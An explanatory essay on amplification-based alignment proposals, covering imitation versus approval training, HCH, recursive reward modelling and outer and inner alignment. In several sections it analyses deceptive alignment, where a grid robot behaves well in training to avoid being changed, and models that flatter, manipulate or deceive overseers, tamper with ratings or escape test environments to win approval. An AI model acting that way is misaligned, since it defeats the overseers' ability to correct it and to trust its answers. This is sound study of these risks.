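# Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training, transparency tools and market making

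## Amplification, imitation and the two alignment questions

Amplification is a family of proposals for training AI models on questions that people cannot judge by themselves. The model learns from a human who uses the model itself as an assistant. The human breaks a hard question into easier ones, has the model answer them, and combines the answers. Training on the result makes the model a better assistant for the next round. In some versions the model imitates the assisted human's answers, while in others it produces its own answers and the assisted human approves or rewards them. The assisted human can also inspect the model for signs that it would act catastrophically outside training. A related scheme, market making, trains one model to predict what a human will end up believing while a second model offers arguments to change that belief.

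All of these schemes start from the difficulty of finding a training signal for some tasks. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks for which neither kind of signal exists, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can't do these jobs or take in enough of them to judge someone else's work. Developers could in principle wait for the outcome, but the outcome of a transit plan takes about ten years to arrive. They therefore tend to use a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that optimizes strongly for reported satisfaction may raise it by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users, and a model more capable than its judges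 has more ways of doing so.

### One round of imitative amplification

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to give the answer that Amp(M) would give.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. M alone could only offer a snap judgement. In Amp(M), the human asks M several smaller questions about how useful each design would be, what each would cost, and what could go wrong with it. Separate copies of M answer these, and the human uses the answers to decide, say, that the cheaper design serves the outlying districts too badly to justify the saving. The original question and this final answer become a training example, from which M learns to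 give the answer without the intermediate steps. The smaller questions can go through the same process. For example, "How useful is each design?" splits into which groups of riders gain or lose, how many people will travel, and how often the service will break down.

M can't look up how much a late bus should count against a higher tax bill. The human makes that judgement when combining the answers, and no outside score defines a good answer. Christiano and colleagues hope that M will learn such values as it learns the skill.

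At the start, M answers at random, so its help is useless and Amp(M) is in effect just H. M first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use M's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and M learns those answers too. Amp(M) improves as M does, so M is always slightly behind the system it is learning to imitate. The division of labour need not be efficient. If ten copies of M directed by a human do 10% better than one copy, M still has something to learn. But the method does require that a person can keep finding ways of splitting questions that help at least a little.

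The 2018 paper tested the loop on five small algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points. Amplification learned them almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Depending on the task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls for help with splitting questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hard-coded algorithm took the place of the human, so the results are decent evidence that the loop is stable when good splits exist but, as Christiano and colleagues say, no evidence on whether people can find good splits for questions like the transit one.

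### What imitation converges to

One round of training aims at a new model M′ with M′(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) for every question Q. The process comes to rest when the model already equals its own amplified version:

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) for every Q.

At that point M answers as H would answer with access to M. Since the M that H consults also answers this way, the result is H consulting H, who consults H, and so on without end. Paul Christiano named this infinite tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. The tree describes the answers a perfectly trained M would give. Nobody would ever build the tree itself, and the trained model might reach the same answers by quite different steps.

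Hubinger explains that a "perfectly trained" M must be a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which requires infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any actual M is an approximation, so the argument about the limit doesn't guarantee how it will answer questions unlike those it was trained on.

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the user cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if H repeats whatever M replies to the same question, then M = Amp(M) holds for any M, however bad. This problem doesn't arise if every chain of subquestions ends in one that H answers without help, because those answers then determine the answers above them. So HCH is only well defined for humans who actually break questions down.

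### Outer and inner alignment

If imitative amplification could be made to work, would the resulting model be safe? In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the property he cares about as intent alignment, meaning that the AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Hubinger divides the question into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really did optimise the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one that pursues something else and happens to score well.

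Hubinger states the outer question more precisely. Let L(M) be the loss of a model M, the quantity that training minimizes, and let L* be the lowest loss any model can reach. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model with L(M) = L* is at least trying to do what we want. The definition says "at least trying" because a tree of humans will get some questions wrong, and Hubinger wants such honest mistakes to be compatible with alignment, since otherwise HCH itself would fail the definition.

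He cares about the optimum, even though no training run reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A loss that produces good behaviour in weak models can stop producing it as stronger models push the loss lower. This is less likely if the optimum is known and safe, though things can still go wrong before training gets there.

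One objection is that almost no loss passes this test. A model that performs perfectly could be changed so that it hacks the operating system before printing the same answer. Its loss would be the same, so it would also be optimal, but it would clearly not be aligned. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which the model affects the world as part of its output. That keeps the definition workable, but the loss then has to account for far more than the text of an answer.

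Hubinger illustrated inner alignment on the AXRP podcast with a model trained to solve small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. The model may have learned to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and both goals produce identical behaviour in training. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, a model that learned to reach the arrow will competently navigate to it instead of the exit. A perfect objective would not have prevented this, because models with either goal score equally well in training, and the training process could produce either one.

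Putting arrows in odd places during training would fix that maze. The harder case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with some other goal behaves well in training so that training will not change it, then acts on its own goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes (complete runs of the task) as possible. There are five episodes, and only the first two are used for training. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes it to go to A in all later ones, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, training does not change it, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that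 understands its situation therefore goes to A throughout training.

Three things have to hold for this to happen:

- the model's objective extends across updates to its parameters;
- the model has some grasp of the objective that training selects for;
- the model expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Once these conditions hold, more training does not obviously help. If a model already scores well for its own reasons, the training process has little to correct, and the model's real objective can stay unchanged. It is unclear how likely this is, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis of how training would turn out speculative.

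### Myopia and competitiveness

One way to rule out deceptive alignment would be to remove the first of those conditions. A *myopic* model chooses each output by a fixed short-term standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH would give, regardless of the output's later effects.

*Per-step* myopia means that the model tries to meet the standard only for its current output. For example, an imitator whose job is to produce the plan a human would produce will give that plan, however complicated, if it is myopic per step. Without myopia, it might give a simpler plan, because a human who follows a simple plan will be easier to imitate afterwards. Imitative amplification is vulnerable to this problem, as Hubinger noted in *AI safety via market making* (2020), because M's answers go to the same human whose behaviour M has to predict.

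*Per-episode* myopia lets a model plan ahead within an episode but not beyond it. A grid robot with this myopia could still work out a route to B over several moves, but it would take that route in the first episode, where training would catch it.

Myopia does not fully solve the problem. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessors reasoned as it does. If it refrains, they presumably did too, and it has avoided the −10. Even a short-sighted agent would then refrain, and the same logic could lead it to behave well in training for the sake of its successors. An agent could also have the short-sighted goal of never pressing the button, though according to the post such goals are unlikely to matter in practice.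 Rewarding a model only for immediate results does not guarantee that its internal reasoning is short-sighted, which is why the proposals call for an overseer to check for myopia directly.

Hubinger requires a proposal to be competitive as well as safe, because a safe scheme can't protect anyone if it is impractical to use. A scheme is *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It is *performance competitive* if the finished model can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

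### Is HCH safe?

Imitative amplification tends towards HCH, so its outer alignment depends on HCH's. Hubinger argues in favour of HCH that it consists only of humans, and that whoever runs the scheme can choose those humans and tell them what to do. All the optimisation in the tree then comes from people following instructions. One can at least reason about the parts and how they interact, which is much harder with an arbitrary model trained for high approval.

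One objection is that human society also consists only of humans, yet it regularly does things that no single sensible person would decide on. The members of the tree also don't have to go wrong independently, because a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail might corrupt one person and then spread to the others through that person's answers.

A natural defence is to let each person see only a few words at a time, which leaves little room for an attack. But then it's unclear how the tree could do anything complicated, except by having people carry out the small mechanical steps of a program that none of them understands. An arbitrary program could be dangerous even if humans carry out every step.

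Hubinger's answer is to instruct the humans not to run arbitrary programs, and to let each of them see a lot of information, since he doubts that HCH can do very much if each human sees only a little. Critics say that instructions tight enough to make HCH safe may also make it weak, and that finding instructions that keep it both safe and capable could take much more alignment work. Hubinger agrees that HCH may well be weak, but he considers this a competitiveness problem rather than an alignment problem.

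Taken literally, that reply would count an HCH as aligned even if its members were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so it is uninformative unless someone specifies how capable the tree has to be. Hubinger conceded the point and restated his view, saying that an HCH of actual humans given careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He would rather discuss HCH for a particular human than at a particular level of capability, because nobody knows what strange measures a given level would require.

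This claim is more modest and more defensible than "HCH is just a bunch of humans". It doesn't really resolve the worry about society, because the instructions apply to individuals and the worry is about what a very large number of them do together. Hubinger accepts that the people in the tree might carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose, and hopes that control over who they are and how they work will be enough to prevent it. He also leaves open whether HCH would be capable enough, which depends on whether a person can always break a task into easier ones or whether some hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of humans can't reproduce.

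### Where the proposals come from

Christiano first described HCH in January 2016. The paper on iterated amplification followed in October 2018, when he was at OpenAI. The model in that paper learned by imitation, but the paper already mentioned the alternative, in which the amplified human supplies a reward for the model to maximise.

Evan Hubinger worked on theoretical AI safety with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI before he became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2019 paper with four co-authors described inner alignment and deceptive alignment. In his May 2020 overview of 11 proposals, he paired each way of training a model with a way of checking it. One of those pairs is approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training. Market making came out just after he completed the list. Hubinger warned that he had selected the versions in the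 overview for analysis, and that the people who invented the underlying ideas might describe them differently.

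## How an amplified overseer trains a model by approval or reward

An amplified overseer can teach a model by writing answers for it to copy, or by judging answers that the model comes up with itself. Let M be the current model, M′ the model in training and Q a question. Imitative amplification minimises

distance( M′(Q), Amp(M)(Q) )

averaged over many questions. Approval-based amplification instead maximises

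Amp(M)( "How good an answer to Q is M′(Q)?" )

over the same questions. Under imitation, the assisted human has to produce a good answer, and M′ loses marks for any departure from it, including an improvement. Under approval, the human only has to recognise a good answer, so M′ can score well with an idea that no person would have had. It can also score well with a bad idea that looks good.

### One round of approval training

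For example, suppose the question is which transit design is better. M's first answer is to build the cheaper one, because the saving would pay for more frequent buses. The human can't tell whether this is right just by reading it, so they ask M smaller questions: how many extra buses the saving would buy, who would lose a direct route, and what the best objection to the answer is. One reply is that the outlying districts would lose their only evening service. The human scores the first answer 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. M then proposes the more expensive design and explains which riders need it. After a similar round of questions, the human scores this answer 0.8.

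The ratings now have to change M. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, gives an update based on REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards that one can't differentiate:

Amp(M)( "How good an answer to Q is X?" ) × ∇ log p(X)

Here X is the answer M gave, p(X) is the probability that M gives it, and ∇ log p(X) is the direction to adjust M's parameters to make X more likely. A higher rating leads to a larger adjustment in that direction. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the rating, such as the average rating, so that below-average answers become less likely. Suppose M recommends the cheaper design 60% of the time and the more expensive one 40% of the time. The average rating is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the cheaper design scores 0.2 below average and the more expensive one 0.3 above it. One update might raise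 the probability of the more expensive design from 40% to about 46%.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments why this needs reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually has to work out which of many actions earned a later reward, but here every answer is rated immediately. Christiano replied that M still outputs its answer one word at a time, so the algorithm needs much the same techniques, though one could also call the problem "contextual bandits". Shah suggested treating each word as an action that earns nothing until the last word, when the overseer rates the whole answer. "One-step" therefore refers to one complete answer. Hubinger calls the signal myopic because nothing that happens after the rating counts towards it.

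The updated M becomes the assistant in the next round, but this doesn't obviously make the next overseer better. William_S puzzled over this with an Atari game, since a model that has learned to pick good moves hasn't necessarily learned to judge them. His solution was to use approval to also train the model to answer the questions involved in judging a move. For example, the human rating M's transit answer might ask, "What is the most useful thing to know about the cheaper design?" If training rewards M for replies that the assisted human finds useful, the next human will learn about the evening service sooner and rate more accurately.

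The human doesn't have to rate every answer. Hubinger notes that M can replace H some fixed fraction of the time, or more often when M is confident. Some current methods use no human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a language model judges whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct, and its judgement is the reward.

Imitation and approval are less distinct than the two formulas suggest. William_S pointed out that the human whom M imitates could search through all possible answers and give the highest-rated one. M would then be imitating approval maximisation, and with unlimited computation both methods would reach the same answer. Shah and Wei Dai, a frequent critic of these proposals, objected that this isn't really imitation, because if the overseer limits their search for safety, M should do the same. William_S replied that it might be hard to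 limit the human's search and keep the system capable, and that someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like.

Wei Dai also worried that over a long training run, M would eventually produce any answer that fools the overseer, and the update would then make that answer more likely. William_S thought that imitation had the same problem and that the overseer would have to be robust to such answers. He hoped that the overseer could examine each new answer with more computation than the last, or reject many good answers to be sure of excluding the bad ones, but he admitted that nobody had yet shown that either would work.

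### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed choosing actions by approval before he described HCH. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay he first published in 2014, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

This makes Arthur worse than an ideal agent in one respect. In chess, he plays moves that would look good to Hugh rather than moves that are good, so the weaker of the two players limits his decisions. Christiano gives several reasons why Arthur could still be much more capable than Hugh. The rating is usually hypothetical, so Arthur can ask what Hugh would say after far more thought than the decision is worth. Hugh can also rate the small steps of Arthur's thinking, such as which line of play to examine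 next. Finally, Hugh can have assistants, including Arthur himself, which is essentially amplification.

The scale Hugh uses for his ratings also matters. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh has to give a very bad rating to driving onto an unsafe bridge and only a small penalty to an unnecessary detour.

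The scheme's main attraction is that its failures are easier to catch. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly and someone will probably notice, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano adds that an agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they wouldn't approve of it killing them. Even a rough understanding of approval should lead it to ask its users what to do, and their answers can improve that understanding. But such agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thinks this is tolerable if the users aren't too far behind the AI, for example if they need a few days to evaluate a decision that it makes in a few seconds.

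### Predicted approval, received approval and long-term goals

An approval-directed agent differs from an agent that tries to get approval, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose again that Hugh has to choose between the two transit designs. An agent directed by predicted approval gives the answer that Hugh, as he is now, would rate highest after long thought. An agent that maximises the rating Hugh actually records may give the same answer, but it would also flatter him, hide the drawbacks or tamper with the record if that raised the rating. An agent with a long-term goal, such as getting as many people as possible onto trams in thirty years' time, gives whatever answer gets the trams built. It may collect high ratings for a while because they keep it in use.

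Predicted and received approval differ in when Hugh makes the judgement. A plan to brainwash Hugh gets a low rating if Arthur predicts what Hugh would say about it now, but a high one if Arthur predicts what Hugh will say once the plan has worked. Christiano describes a version in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters after the fact, and says that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate them. But he concedes that Arthur's prediction depends partly on what Arthur does, since this affects what Hugh does later, and he wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high.

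The distinction is also harder to maintain for a model that answers questions, because Hugh has to read an answer before he can rate it, and reading it may mislead him. Even an agent directed by predicted approval could choose a wrong answer that Hugh would rate highly. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well, since Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a step that searches for errors in his ratings. This only helps if Hugh can follow those steps. According to Arbital, the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing internal goals.

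The difference between long-term goals and short-term preferences is also a matter of degree. A chess player may prefer to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect by winning, or live a fulfilling life. Christiano says in Arbital's essay on act-based agents that he doesn't know where on this scale the important differences lie.

As with the maze and its green arrow, we can't tell these agents apart by their good scores in training. Christiano compared them with humans, whom evolution selected for having offspring but who don't reliably try to have as many as possible. He later became more optimistic that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, could produce approval-directed agents. Hubinger suggests that Amp(M) could help by checking that M is myopic, which would rule out the long-term goal.

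### Byrnes's case for approval without amplification

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, wants to keep approval-directed agents and drop amplification. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), "IDA" stands for iterated distillation and amplification, where distillation means training a model on what the amplified system does. He doesn't think any of these algorithms would work very well. He thinks the resulting systems would be too weak to matter much to the danger from superintelligence or to its solution, and would be closer in importance to internet search engines.

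He defends approval-directed agents with an analogy from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function may edit the function to return a bigger number. The remedy is to evaluate each plan with the current function, which gives the editing plan a low score. Similarly, an agent that maximises a human's evaluation may manipulate the human, and the remedy is to have the human evaluate the plan before any manipulation.

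Byrnes sees two difficulties with this remedy. First, a powerful AI would consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for the person, which might be wrong in ways that matter. Second, the substitute would have only the person's knowledge, so it couldn't judge a plan that depended on undiscovered physics.

Byrnes's evidence that the remedy can still work comes from human pride. Suppose that Alex admires Hugh (now a role model rather than Christiano's overseer), and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick, finds the thought unpleasant and usually drops the idea. Alex therefore judges the plan by Hugh's imagined reaction before the real Hugh can be fooled. Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", which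 he hypothesises is part of the brain's innate reward system.

One commenter replied that humans may have the second difficulty too, since the most brilliant people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and less often into philosophy or long-term strategy, where others can't. If so, humans aren't evidence that the difficulty can be solved. The commenter also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good. Byrnes replied that his point was narrower. Someone can act out of pride even when sure that nobody will find out, so a brain can be motivated by imagined approval, and it may be worth finding out how.

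Another commenter disputed Byrnes's doubts about amplification. The commenter noted that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved an open problem in mathematics, so an argument that such training can't reach superhuman ability might also rule out results like this one. This isn't a very strong reply, because a capable model doesn't show that amplification is a good way to make one. The commenter also raised a more interesting problem for Byrnes, which is that copies of an AI might come to seek approval from one another instead of from people, and their shared values could then drift.

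Byrnes says he has no plan for building such an agent and doesn't know whether the human case will solve his two difficulties. The human case makes it more believable that a capable mind could work this way, but it gives no reason to expect that rewarding a model with ratings would produce such a mind.

### Why move away from imitation?

Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that tested question-splitting with people, moved from imitative to approval-based amplification, even though the end point of approval training is harder to describe than HCH. According to Wei Dai's summary of an email exchange, Christiano's reason was that the overseer at some point becomes more capable than anything M's architecture can represent. M then can't copy the overseer exactly, and its closest copy may be a bad answer.

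For example, the assisted human might write a twenty-page comparison of the transit designs that narrowly favours the more expensive one. A model too small to follow the reasoning could reproduce the headings, the tone and most of the figures, then recommend the cheaper design. Its wording would be very close to the original, but approval training would give it a low rating. A single paragraph with the right recommendation and a sound reason could get a high one. Christiano gave the example of a robot picking up a glass. If it only approximately imitates the right movement, there is no particular reason to expect it to end up holding the glass. He expects this problem all the time in amplification, since M always lags behind the system it copies.

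Wei Dai responded that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and adjust their difficulty to how well the model was learning. He got no reply. His suggestion seems a reasonable defence of imitation, though the overseer would have to judge which simplifications preserve what matters. A better measure of distance would also have to distinguish important errors from harmless ones, which is much of what an approval rating does.

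Approval may also require less expertise from the overseer than imitation does. Wei Dai gave the example of a task that includes trying to break a new cipher. To teach this by imitation, the overseer needs to know how to split codebreaking into steps, which takes near-expert skill. An overseer who only rates attempts might need to know much less. William Saunders, who took part in the email exchange, found approval easier to test with human participants but still leaned towards imitation where possible.

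### Recursive reward modelling

Some tasks require many actions over time rather than a single answer. For example, a city might want a model to plan its entire transit system by running surveys, drafting routes and revising the budget over several months. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger, Everitt et al., 2018) divides such a problem into two parts. A *reward model* learns from the user's feedback to score behaviour as the user would, and an agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximise those scores.

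In *recursive* reward modelling, agents from earlier rounds help the user give feedback. To judge the transit plan, the user might have one agent audit the budget and another check the passenger forecasts. Hubinger treats this as a form of amplification in which Amp(M) gives the feedback, the reward model learns from it, and the next M learns to maximise the reward model's output. The agents can all be copies of one model but don't have to be.

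Rewards over many steps let M learn strategies that one-step approval would miss. For example, a survey may cost money now and prove useful only later, when the final routes fit residents' needs. Under approval training, M gets credit for the survey only if the overseer can see its value when M proposes it. Recursive reward modelling can reward M for the survey's results, even if no overseer would have thought of running one.

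The same feature can reward manipulation. Suppose M words the survey so that residents seem to want trams, and months later the overseer gives the tram plan a high score because it matches the survey. Reinforcement learning then strengthens everything that led to the score, including the loaded questions. Under one-step approval, the overseer would judge the questions when M proposed them, and the plan's later success wouldn't raise that rating. Researchers have compared these two kinds of training. David Lindner discussed such work on AXRP in 2025, including its relevance to superhuman systems whose bad behaviour people might not notice.

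Oversight also becomes harder. If the reward covers many steps, an overseer can no longer require per-step myopia, because the task requires planning ahead. The overseer could still check for per-episode myopia, treating the whole transit project as one episode. Hubinger suspects that this is a less natural way for a model to behave and may be much harder to verify. If the models aren't myopic even in this sense, they might care about different things in the final plan and compete for control over it, making the system less useful and less safe. Users can also give feedback on how the agent reasoned, but Leike and colleagues make this optional and warn that it may be difficult if people can't interpret the model.

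### Two hybrids of amplification and reinforcement learning

Hubinger also describes two ways of adding reinforcement learning without giving up imitation. In the first, developers train a single model M to imitate Amp(M) and also reward it for how well a human performs some task with its answers. In the second, they train a separate agent by reinforcement learning while training M to imitate Amp(M) and to give the human the information needed to predict the agent's actions and their results. They then discard the agent and use only M. Both schemes add a loss for signs of catastrophic behaviour. The idea of training an agent together with a question-answerer that has all the agent's knowledge goes back to a comment by Christiano, which Hubinger quotes in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020).

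In theory, either hybrid should still tend towards HCH if developers gradually reduce the weight on reinforcement learning to zero. Before the weight reaches zero, rewarding the single model for changing what a human does may teach it to trick that human, and rewarding it over many steps may make it less myopic. With two models, M only has to help with prediction, so its own training signal stays myopic. The separate agent remains a risk until developers discard it, since it could try to escape its test environment or choose actions to influence what M learns.

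## What approval training converges to, and whether that is safe

Imitative amplification tends towards HCH, a tree made up only of people, whereas approval training tends towards a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise their approval. This makes it much harder to say whether a model that met the approval objective perfectly would be safe.

### Three rounds of training

Call the untrained model M₀ and the models after one, two and three rounds M₁, M₂ and M₃. Suppose that every round succeeds perfectly, so the new model always gives the answer its overseer rates highest. Then for every question Q:

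M₁(Q) = the answer X that maximises Amp(M₀)( "How good an answer to Q is X?" )

M₂(Q) = the answer X that maximises Amp(M₁)( "How good an answer to Q is X?" )

M₃(Q) = the answer X that maximises Amp(M₂)( "How good an answer to Q is X?" )

M₀ answers at random, so the first overseer is in effect a person alone, and M₁ gives whatever answers that person likes best. The second overseer is a person helped by M₁, and the third is a person helped by M₂. So M₃ maximises the approval of a human consulting M₂, which maximised the approval of a human consulting M₁, which maximised the approval of a human with no useful help. Hubinger gets the limiting tree by continuing in this way without end. If the process settles, it settles on a model for which

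M(Q) = the answer X that maximises Amp(M)( "How good an answer to Q is X?" )

whereas imitation settles where M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q).

Suppose the human rating a transit proposal asks what the cheaper design would do to the outlying districts. In HCH, another person would write what they think. In the approval tree, a model gives the reply that its own overseer liked best. M₁ learned from an unaided person, who may have preferred a short, confident reply with a figure in it, and who had no way to check that figure. The human in round two relies on such replies when rating other answers, and M₂ learns from those ratings.

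The limit also differs from the answer that HCH would most approve of. That answer would come from a single maximiser whose raters are all human. Developers could aim for it by training one model to approximate HCH through imitation, then training a second model for the first one's approval. In ordinary approval training, the helpers are maximisers too. If each human asks three questions, a tree three rounds deep contains 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 answers that a model chose for approval. As Hubinger points out, the models at different levels also have different overseers to please, so understanding one doesn't tell us how the others will behave.

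### What each method selects

Suppose M could give three answers to the transit question. The first recommends the more expensive design with an unusual timetable that no planner had thought of. The second makes the standard case for the same design, and is what the human would have written. The third recommends the cheaper design based on a polished but incorrect passenger forecast. The scores below are out of 10.

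| Answer | True worth | Approval | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New timetable | 7 | 7 | Sound approval |
| Standard case | 6 | 6.5 | Imitation |
| Wrong forecast | 2 | 9 | Gamed approval |

Imitation produces the standard case because that is the closest of the three answers to what the human would have written. It misses the better timetable but also avoids the forecast. If the human ranks the answers by their true worth, perhaps because an assistant has exposed the error in the forecast, approval training selects the timetable. If the human instead rates the forecast at 9, approval training selects the forecast, which is the worst of the three.

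In this example, approval is worth one point more than imitation when it works and four points less when it fails. If the forecast wins with probability p, approval's expected value is 7(1 − p) + 2p, which exceeds imitation's 6 only if p is below 20%. The numbers are made up, but the example shows that approval can be better than imitation on most questions and still be worse on average.

### The argument from gaming

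Hubinger doubts that anyone can guarantee outer alignment for the approval tree. His argument has three premises:

1. The tree contains models that maximise human approval.
2. Some bad answers win more approval than any good answer.
3. Strong optimisation finds those bad answers.

If these are all true, a model that reaches the optimum will sometimes give a bad answer because the answer is convincing. Hubinger's definition of alignment allows honest mistakes, such as a person in HCH might make by passing on a wrong forecast they believe, but the approval-maximising model gives the forecast because other people will believe it.

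The first premise follows from the derivation if training reaches its maximum. Actual training will stop short of it, which may keep the model from giving the most misleading answers. But safety then depends on the model being a fairly poor optimiser, and developers will be trying to improve the model.

Christiano, who favours approval, accepts that the second premise is a real worry. His *In defense of maximization* says that people care about good consequences and use approval as a proxy, and that the two are especially likely to differ at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one the overseer misunderstands, or one presented with an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing the action could compromise the overseer's computer and give the agent control of the rating.

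He has four replies:

- The overseer rates actions rather than outcomes, so an agent can't win approval by finding some perverse state of the world that technically meets a goal. It would have to mislead or attack the overseer.
- Other AI systems of similar ability can help with the rating, for example by arguing for rival proposals.
- Slightly weaker systems can look for flaws in the rating process beforehand, which matters most for attacks that would do irreversible damage at once.
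- The agent's internal steps can also be approval-directed.

Christiano concludes that gaming probably doesn't rule out the approach, though he would be more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

The second and third replies rely on helpers, and in the limiting tree the helpers are approval maximisers too. The replies can still work. If a person alone can reliably judge answers to the simplest questions, M₁ will answer those well. The next overseer can then judge slightly harder questions, and so on up the tree. But an overseer who is easy to fool will train a bad helper, and every overseer above may rely on that helper, so this defence works only if the second premise is false at every level. According to Wei Dai, William Saunders believed that approval training could be outer aligned but still needed to argue more fully why it wouldn't fail.

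The third premise doesn't require deceptive intent. Suppose an overseer rates equally good answers with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-rated of ten answers will be overrated by about 1.5 points, and the highest-rated of a thousand by about 3.2 points. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Choosing the highest-rated answer favours answers that the overseer has overrated, and the average error grows with the number of answers compared.

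Training can also search for these attacks, even if the model never thinks about the overseer, which is why Wei Dai worried about long training runs. Hubinger replied that he expects the training process to be much less clever than the model, and slow enough for an overseer to notice what is happening. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because an unintelligent process with enough computation could eventually find every attack.

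In the comments on William_S's post, Wei Dai suggested replacing maximising with *quantilizing*, which means choosing at random from the best-rated fraction of the answers a model would ordinarily give. Suppose M ordinarily gives the standard case 69% of the time, the timetable 30% and the forecast 1%. The best-rated tenth of its answers then contains all of the forecast's 1% and 9 of the timetable's 30 percentage points. Choosing from that tenth, M picks the forecast one time in ten and the timetable nine times, for an expected worth of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. This is better than imitation's 6 and much better than full maximisation's 2.

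However, a tree involves many such choices. If ten helpers each have a 10% chance of giving a misleading answer, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will. A quantilizer would also miss some of the best answers, and Wei Dai worried about how much this would reduce performance.

So the argument shows that no guarantee exists at present. Hubinger has also made the stronger claim that the tree is "very much not a safe tree" if people can game human approval. That would follow only if gaming still works when the people giving approval have very good help, which the argument doesn't establish.

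### Turner's objection to graders

Alex Turner, in an essay with Garrett Baker, objects to any agent whose main aim is a high score from a grader. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously, and who could make him care either about working hard or about doing what she would judge to be working hard. At first the results look the same. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve the teacher a little too highly. A son who cares about her judgement will start spending time near the gym teacher, which a son who cares about working hard has no reason to do. As the first son gets cleverer, he'll find stranger and more effective flaws in her judgement.

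Turner thinks the problem would arise even without complicated human values. A clever enough agent searching over real-world plans would also exploit a grader for making diamonds, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. He also doubts that making the grader smarter along with the agent would help, because he suspects that even a human-level agent could exploit a human-level grader if it knew how the grading worked. Letting the grader give many answers the top mark doesn't remove the problem either, since some of those answers will probably be bad.

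If Turner is right, inner alignment makes approval training less safe, because a model that pursues the training objective looks for whatever the overseer will rate highly. Turner doesn't object to using ratings as a training signal, and he would accept a model that learned from them to care about good transit plans for their own sake. Such a model would be safer because it had failed to adopt the training objective.

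Turner's argument is most convincing for an agent that searches a huge space of plans. He grants that a person choosing between three research projects might reject the best one because they considered it in a bad mood, but this would hardly be a catastrophe. It's unclear how much searching a trained model would do, so we can't tell from his argument how soon the problem would arise.

### Does imitation avoid the problem?

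Saunders (William_S) pointed out that the imitated human may also search for approved answers. In the transit example, that human could ask for a rating of all three answers and write down the forecast, so imitation would also get an answer worth 2. Hubinger's assurance that HCH consists only of humans doesn't help if those humans do the same maximisation themselves.

Instructions against this kind of search might also make the system less capable. For example, Saunders didn't see how imitation could discover better ways of splitting questions than people already use, unless someone searched for splits the overseer approved of.

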